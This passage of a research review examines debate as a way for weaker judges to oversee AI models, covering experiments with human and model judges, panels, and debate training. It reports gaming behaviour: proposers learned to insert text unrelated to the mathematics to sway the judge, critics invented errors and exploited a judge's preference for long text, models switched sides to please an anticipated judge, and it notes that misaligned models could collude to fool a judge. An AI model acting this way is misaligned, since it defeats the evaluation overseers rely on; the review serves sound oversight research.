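Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. After the debate, 89 people answered a question about a different pair of statements on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about the same rate as people who answered about the statements they had seen debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But it is weak evidence of any wider change in belief, because 58.4% is not significantly better than chance and the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 15 points in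 one direction to 13 in the other.

### People and models as judges

According to the title of the 2026 study, humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. Eight models first judged the same debates using their own knowledge. The researchers then instructed each model to hold a general belief about the topic that was right in half the cases and wrong in the rest. This brought most models' accuracy before the debate close to 50%, as it was for people.

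| Judge | Own knowledge: before → after | Assigned belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8%* |
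| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 44.2% → 39.8% |

An asterisk marks a change that is significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results are too mixed to support the title as it stands. When the models used their own knowledge, one improved significantly, one got significantly worse, and the other six changes could be due to chance. The five larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve, and all five ended with far higher scores than the human judges. For these questions, GPT-5.2 would be a better judge than the people in this study, even though the people improved more.

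When the models started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points and GPT-4o gained seven, about as much as people gained across the three groups. But an assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The models had instructions to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, though they could change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. With a wrong belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6% after the debates. It may have been keeping to the assigned perspective as instructed, rather than finding the false side more convincing.

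Gemma's large loss depends mainly on the order of the arguments. Each model judged every debate twice, once with each side first. Using its own knowledge, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and only 27% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83% and 42%. Both seem to have favoured whichever argument they read first. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such bias when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs. A developer could detect this fault by swapping the arguments. The small models' losses are better evidence of bad judging than of a general difference between people and AI.

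How much judges could learn may explain much of the remaining contrast. Claude Opus 4.5 knew far more about these topics than most participants did, but perhaps little that Gemini 3 Flash did not know. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it knows better than the judge. How much there was to learn may also explain why people gained less here than in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiment.

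Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged consultancies, so the study can't show whether the other models would have done better with debate than with consultancy. When Claude Sonnet 4 used its own knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, a slightly larger drop than after debates.

Rahman and colleagues got their best results when they had GPT-4o play their human judges, using each judge's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates in which the debaters also knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But the gain is hard to explain, and Carro and colleagues found no similar benefit when they assigned beliefs to models, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

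Rahman and colleagues also had models, but no people, judge 184 claims about the climate to see whether their findings extended beyond COVID-19. Accuracy fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong side and was more stable in debates. About 80% of the claims were true, so a model could score well by accepting nearly all of them.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether panels of judges would help. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 panels of three and counted each panel's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted votes by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

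Most of the advantage over single judges comes from taking a majority vote. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time. Adding more judges would help further only if their errors remained independent, which they don't when judges share a misconception.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, although they became more confident. People who instead exchanged short messages with two AI judges improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not statistically significant.

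Among model judges with assigned beliefs, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to agree on a verdict, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority often gave in, whether they were right or wrong. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the gain. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement by itself.

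### Trusting the AI's answer

A supervisor may know nothing about a question but still have a strong belief about the adviser. Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in which 192 people questioned a model. In another experiment, they gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on similar subjects. These participants also knew that the model was usually right. They stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate.

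The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. They ended up right on 73% to 74% of the questions, while GPT-4 was right on 75%. One participant who grew surer of a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Some increase in confidence was still reasonable. When a model is right three times out of four, a search that turns up nothing against its answer is weak evidence for that answer. But non-experts searched where they were unlikely to find the mistake.

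Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of its questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. A model that can't identify its own mistake is not well placed to help others find it. An opponent with an incentive to find the mistake might do better, but this experiment did not include one.

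The experiment with 192 people did include a very short debate. Half of the participants read one argument for each answer before they questioned the model. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half. Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong. Since the model was usually right, this had a limited effect on overall accuracy.

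Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people using a scalable oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model. The two studies of prior beliefs did not test this, because their consultants had to defend assigned answers. In practice, a supervisor would usually start with the model's own answer, and debate would have to correct the supervisor's trust in that answer.

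### What the debaters believe

Debaters' beliefs matter as well. The claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie assumes that the debater defending a false answer knows it is false. A debater that believes a false answer might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared how four models argued for and against their own views. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer. To identify each model's view, the researchers asked every question five times and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent when the wording changed.

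All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared many of the debaters' views. It usually chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, with about 85% agreement across repeated debates. Another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views, rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models argue badly for views they do not hold. Because the questions had no right answers, the experiment could not measure whether the judge became more accurate.

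Before some of the debates, the researchers described to the model a judge who was likely to disagree with its view, then let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. A debater that behaves this way would reinforce a judge's mistaken belief whenever that was the easier way to win.

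## Training models to win debates

Most experiments so far have tested judges' verdicts on debaters that had not been trained to debate. A developer who trains a model with debate also needs to know whether the model's own answers improve, and whether the judge stays reliable as the model adapts to it.

Finding that a critic doesn't improve a judge's verdicts doesn't settle either question. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, with or without a critic, and the proposer then trains against this judge for thousands of steps. Without a critic, the proposer learns to make the mistakes the judge tends to miss, and the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. With a critic that points those mistakes out, accuracy stays at 80%. An experiment run before this training would have found no benefit from the critic. An experiment can also find a benefit that later disappears, if training teaches the critic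 to mislead the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges became more accurate with trained debaters but not with trained consultants. The researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for, so they could not see whether training led the model to choose better ones.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

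In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the people who score a model's outputs. The team expects developers to rely increasingly on such judges, because no program can check the quality of an essay or a research plan, and people can't read an agent's record of millions of tokens quickly enough to score it.

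The team used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, with half for training and half for testing. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as proposer, wrote a solution that ended in a final answer. The same model, acting as critic, then wrote a critique of the solution. In each role, it could reason privately before writing. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answer was right.

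The team kept the judge fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. With six votes for the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the team trained some proposers with the judge but no critic, and one with an answer checker instead of a judge. The proposer trained with the answer checker shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect rewards.

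To follow the judge's reliability, the team calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

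For example, suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. If the judge later approves 67 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the share it approves rises from 72% to 91%, but the MCC falls to 0.25. The proposer gets more reward even though the judge has become much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

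### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, as did the correlation between the judge's judgments and the truth. The proposer had learned to add text that was unrelated to the mathematics and meant to sway the judge. One kind of addition appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

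With a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth lasted much longer. The proposer's accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and then stayed close to it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The team measures the benefit as a share of the gap between the first and last rows. With the unrounded figures, that share is (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67, or about 45%.

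That percentage is uncertain, and it makes a gain of two points sound large. The first two rows combine three runs without a critic and four with one, but the last row comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

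Comparing peaks also leaves out how far accuracy falls afterward, which the team considers more important in practice. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may keep training long after it has begun to fall. With a critic, training too long would have reduced accuracy much less.

Slower learning may account for some of this stability. The team cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player game stable. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much the slower learning mattered.

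The team also tried two ways to protect the judge without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation, and having the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy.

Exploitation appeared sooner when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. The proposer's gains in reward also carried over better to new problems when the reward came from the judge rather than the answer checker. The team's explanation is that the judge may have the same weakness on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a model that exploits the judge successfully on a few problems could learn to try it on all of them.

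### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic did not learn to be honest. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Some of its critiques identified steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem or relied on emphatic language. When the team instead asked it for the strongest evidence against every solution, the critic ended up behaving the same way.

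A shorter post with the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Only the proposer's first answer matters after training, so it is acceptable for the critic to lie if its attacks lead the proposer to give better answers. This works only if the attacks succeed more often against wrong solutions than against right ones.

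In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, the judge favoured long text, and the critic soon won almost every exchange. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. When every solution earns close to nothing, the proposer can no longer learn from the rewards which solutions are better. The critic also has the advantage of going second, because it can fit its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

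The team therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and training went about equally well with all three limits. Even so, the team thinks "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

Word limits can make critiques inadequate, perhaps most often on the tasks for which developers most need debate. A critic can explain in 100 words that a solution divides by zero, but may need far more to show that a long research plan depends on a false assumption.

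Recognising a wrong answer was not enough either. In a separate test, the team trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when its reward depended on its own assessment, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

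### When an extra round helped

Most experiments with untrained models had found little benefit from letting debaters reply to each other. Elasky and colleagues had left open whether training would change this, and the DeepMind team found a case in which replies helped.

The team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The proposer exploited this judge quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. Letting the proposer rebut the critique protected the judge further, and the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. In preliminary trials with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference, because a single critique already kept that judge reliable.

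The exchanges were poor. The critic often invented errors, and the proposer responded with accusations and emphatic language of its own. But after a rebuttal, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics. The team calls this only a tentative sign in favour of longer debates.

In another test, the team told the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but rose with training to a similar peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. With the weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy recovered even when the critic was also told to mislead, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

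The team acknowledges that this was a mild test, because a model may drop an instruction much more easily than a learned habit. The team also warns that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Debate training is meant for models that are not yet misaligned.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained debaters at about the same time and saw answers improve while the judge became less reliable. Their proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The debates covered problems from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the short version of the debate, the critic responded once, and the long version added a reply from the proposer and a second response from the critic.

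With this judge, both versions led to more accurate answers than training the proposer without a critic, but less accurate answers than training it with the answer key. After about 50 steps of the long version, though, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic, which always spoke last, had learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were right.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge. It also began to reject correct solutions, though more gradually. With this judge, the proposer's accuracy was similar under every protocol, because the judge could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, even without a critic.

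A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct solutions, as long as the judge approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 70% of the solutions are correct, and the judge approves 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 42.5% of the time, while a judge that approved everything would be right 70% of the time. But a correct solution receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct solutions. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, this difference disappears.

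These results are preliminary. The published curves show one run of each protocol, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic. They had not yet tested whether a critic that stays the same throughout training would do as well.

The DeepMind team attributes the different outcomes mainly to the starting models and problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. In DeepMind's experiment, the model still had much to learn as proposer and critic. The team also used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all of the model's parameters.

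The length of the critiques may matter just as much. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per critique, several times DeepMind's longest limit. DeepMind's critic overwhelmed the judge when it had no word limit. Running the Qwen experiment with a limit of 100 words would help separate the two explanations.

### Adding a critic and making it stronger

Training runs are expensive, and they change the proposer and the critic together. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, used best-of-N to adjust the two separately. They generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With rebuttals, each question took more than 52,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500.

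For each solution, the method first favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. It then favours the solutions that keep the highest scores after those critiques. Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B a 70% chance. The strongest critique of A lowers its score to 20%, while the strongest critique of B lowers its score only to 60%. A proposer selected on the judge's initial scores would submit A, while one selected on the scores after critique would submit B.

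The researchers could vary the strength of the selection without generating anything new. If they rank N solutions from worst to best, draw n of them at random with replacement and keep the best, the solution with rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed.

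Arcadia Alignment tested this on 28 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater and weaker open models as judges. The questions covered competition programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this decline and also helped with the Lean proofs. Optimising the critic made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

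The researchers used too few questions to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. One of them later found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking out the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques therefore seems to come from giving the judge many chances to assess a solution, which makes its score less noisy.

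One of the published examples also shows that a more convincing critique is not always more accurate. In the problem, a walker moves at random along the branches of a tree until it has visited every point. In a simple case, the walker starts at a centre joined to two other points. The first move reaches one of them, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average. The average total is therefore five moves, but the proposer's formula gives six.

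A weak critique worked out this case, also got six, and dismissed the match as accidental. It still called the formula wrong but could not show a case where it failed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique got four and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on this case, so the verdict was correct, but four was also wrong. The judge had not worked out the correct number, so a similar critique could presumably have led it to reject a correct formula.

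DeepMind's results, by contrast, suggest that training the critic matters. In preliminary trials, debate with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without a critic. A fixed critic may be enough when the proposer only chooses among 50 solutions it has already written, as in best-of-N. Over a long training run, however, the proposer can learn what that critic tends to miss and produce solutions it would almost never have written at the start. Best-of-N experiments can't show this effect or whether a trick learned on one question spreads to others.

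### The image experiment with a consultant

A 2026 remake of the 2018 image experiment produced more evidence that a critic mainly protects a judge from exploitation. The original compared debate only with pixels chosen at random. The remake added a consultant, who picks a label for the image and chooses all the evidence the judge sees.

The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In debate, the proposer picked a label and two of the cells, and a critic chose the other two to make that label look less likely. They first used a judge that had been trained on randomly chosen cells and was not trained further. A search program found the best moves for each side. The figures show how often the proposer or consultant picked the correct label.

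| Images | Consultancy | Debate (four turns) | Average over all sets of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |

The consultant searched all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, and sometimes found one that made the judge very confident in a wrong label. Its labels became less accurate as it searched harder. Adding a critic prevented this, because the proposer no longer controlled all the evidence. But debate did little better than the method in the last column, which involves no strategy and picks the label the judge finds most likely on average over every possible set of cells.

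The researchers then trained the judges on the evidence that each protocol produced, and told them which label the proposer had picked. On the digits, the consultant now picked the correct label 94% of the time, and the six versions of debate scored between 88% and 94%. The judges had learned to accept the label most of the time, but they penalized false labels enough that the proposer usually picked the true one. Once the judge was harder to exploit, the critic added little.

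These results may not extend to debates in words. The agents could not explain anything to the judge, so they could not do its reasoning for it, which is a large part of what debate is supposed to offer. Letting the agents send one extra bit of information with each cell did not help. Averaging over random evidence is also unusually effective for images, whereas a few random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a question about its plot.

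### Making the prover find the mistake

None of these training experiments tested obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters may know that an argument contains a false step but neither can find it. In the older form of debate, the critic has to find that step, so the dishonest side wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that shifts the burden to the side making the argument.

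The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can check. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins.

Suppose an argument has ten steps and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being true. In a simplified version of the scoring, a prover who claims an estimate is too low gains 0.1 if the step is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The step is true nine times out of ten, so the prover gains nothing on average. The conclusion needs all ten steps to be true, so a 90% chance for each is not enough to establish it.

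Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely, has only a 37% chance of holding, so tiny doubts about the steps can make the conclusion unlikely. An argument based on several tests that each support the same conclusion would be more stable.

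If the prover can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but it could make the protocol useless for some subjects, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. One researcher who admired the mathematics said that, for this reason among others, the theorem should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. In the July 2026 version, three new co-authors corrected an error in the main result caused by the original definition of stability.

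In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with this protocol on QuALITY questions. The prover and estimator were both small Llama 3 models, starting with a one-billion-parameter version, and larger commercial models checked the final claims. The estimator learned from the squared difference between its probabilities and the checkers' verdicts, while the prover was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

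Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds. In a published example, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it had access to the story.

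Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not lead to strategies that models can learn by standard training, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the models were too weak to split up a claim sensibly or judge the parts, and so never played the game that the theory describes. The debates were also short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then training the two together, and only then testing them on arguments designed to hide a mistake.
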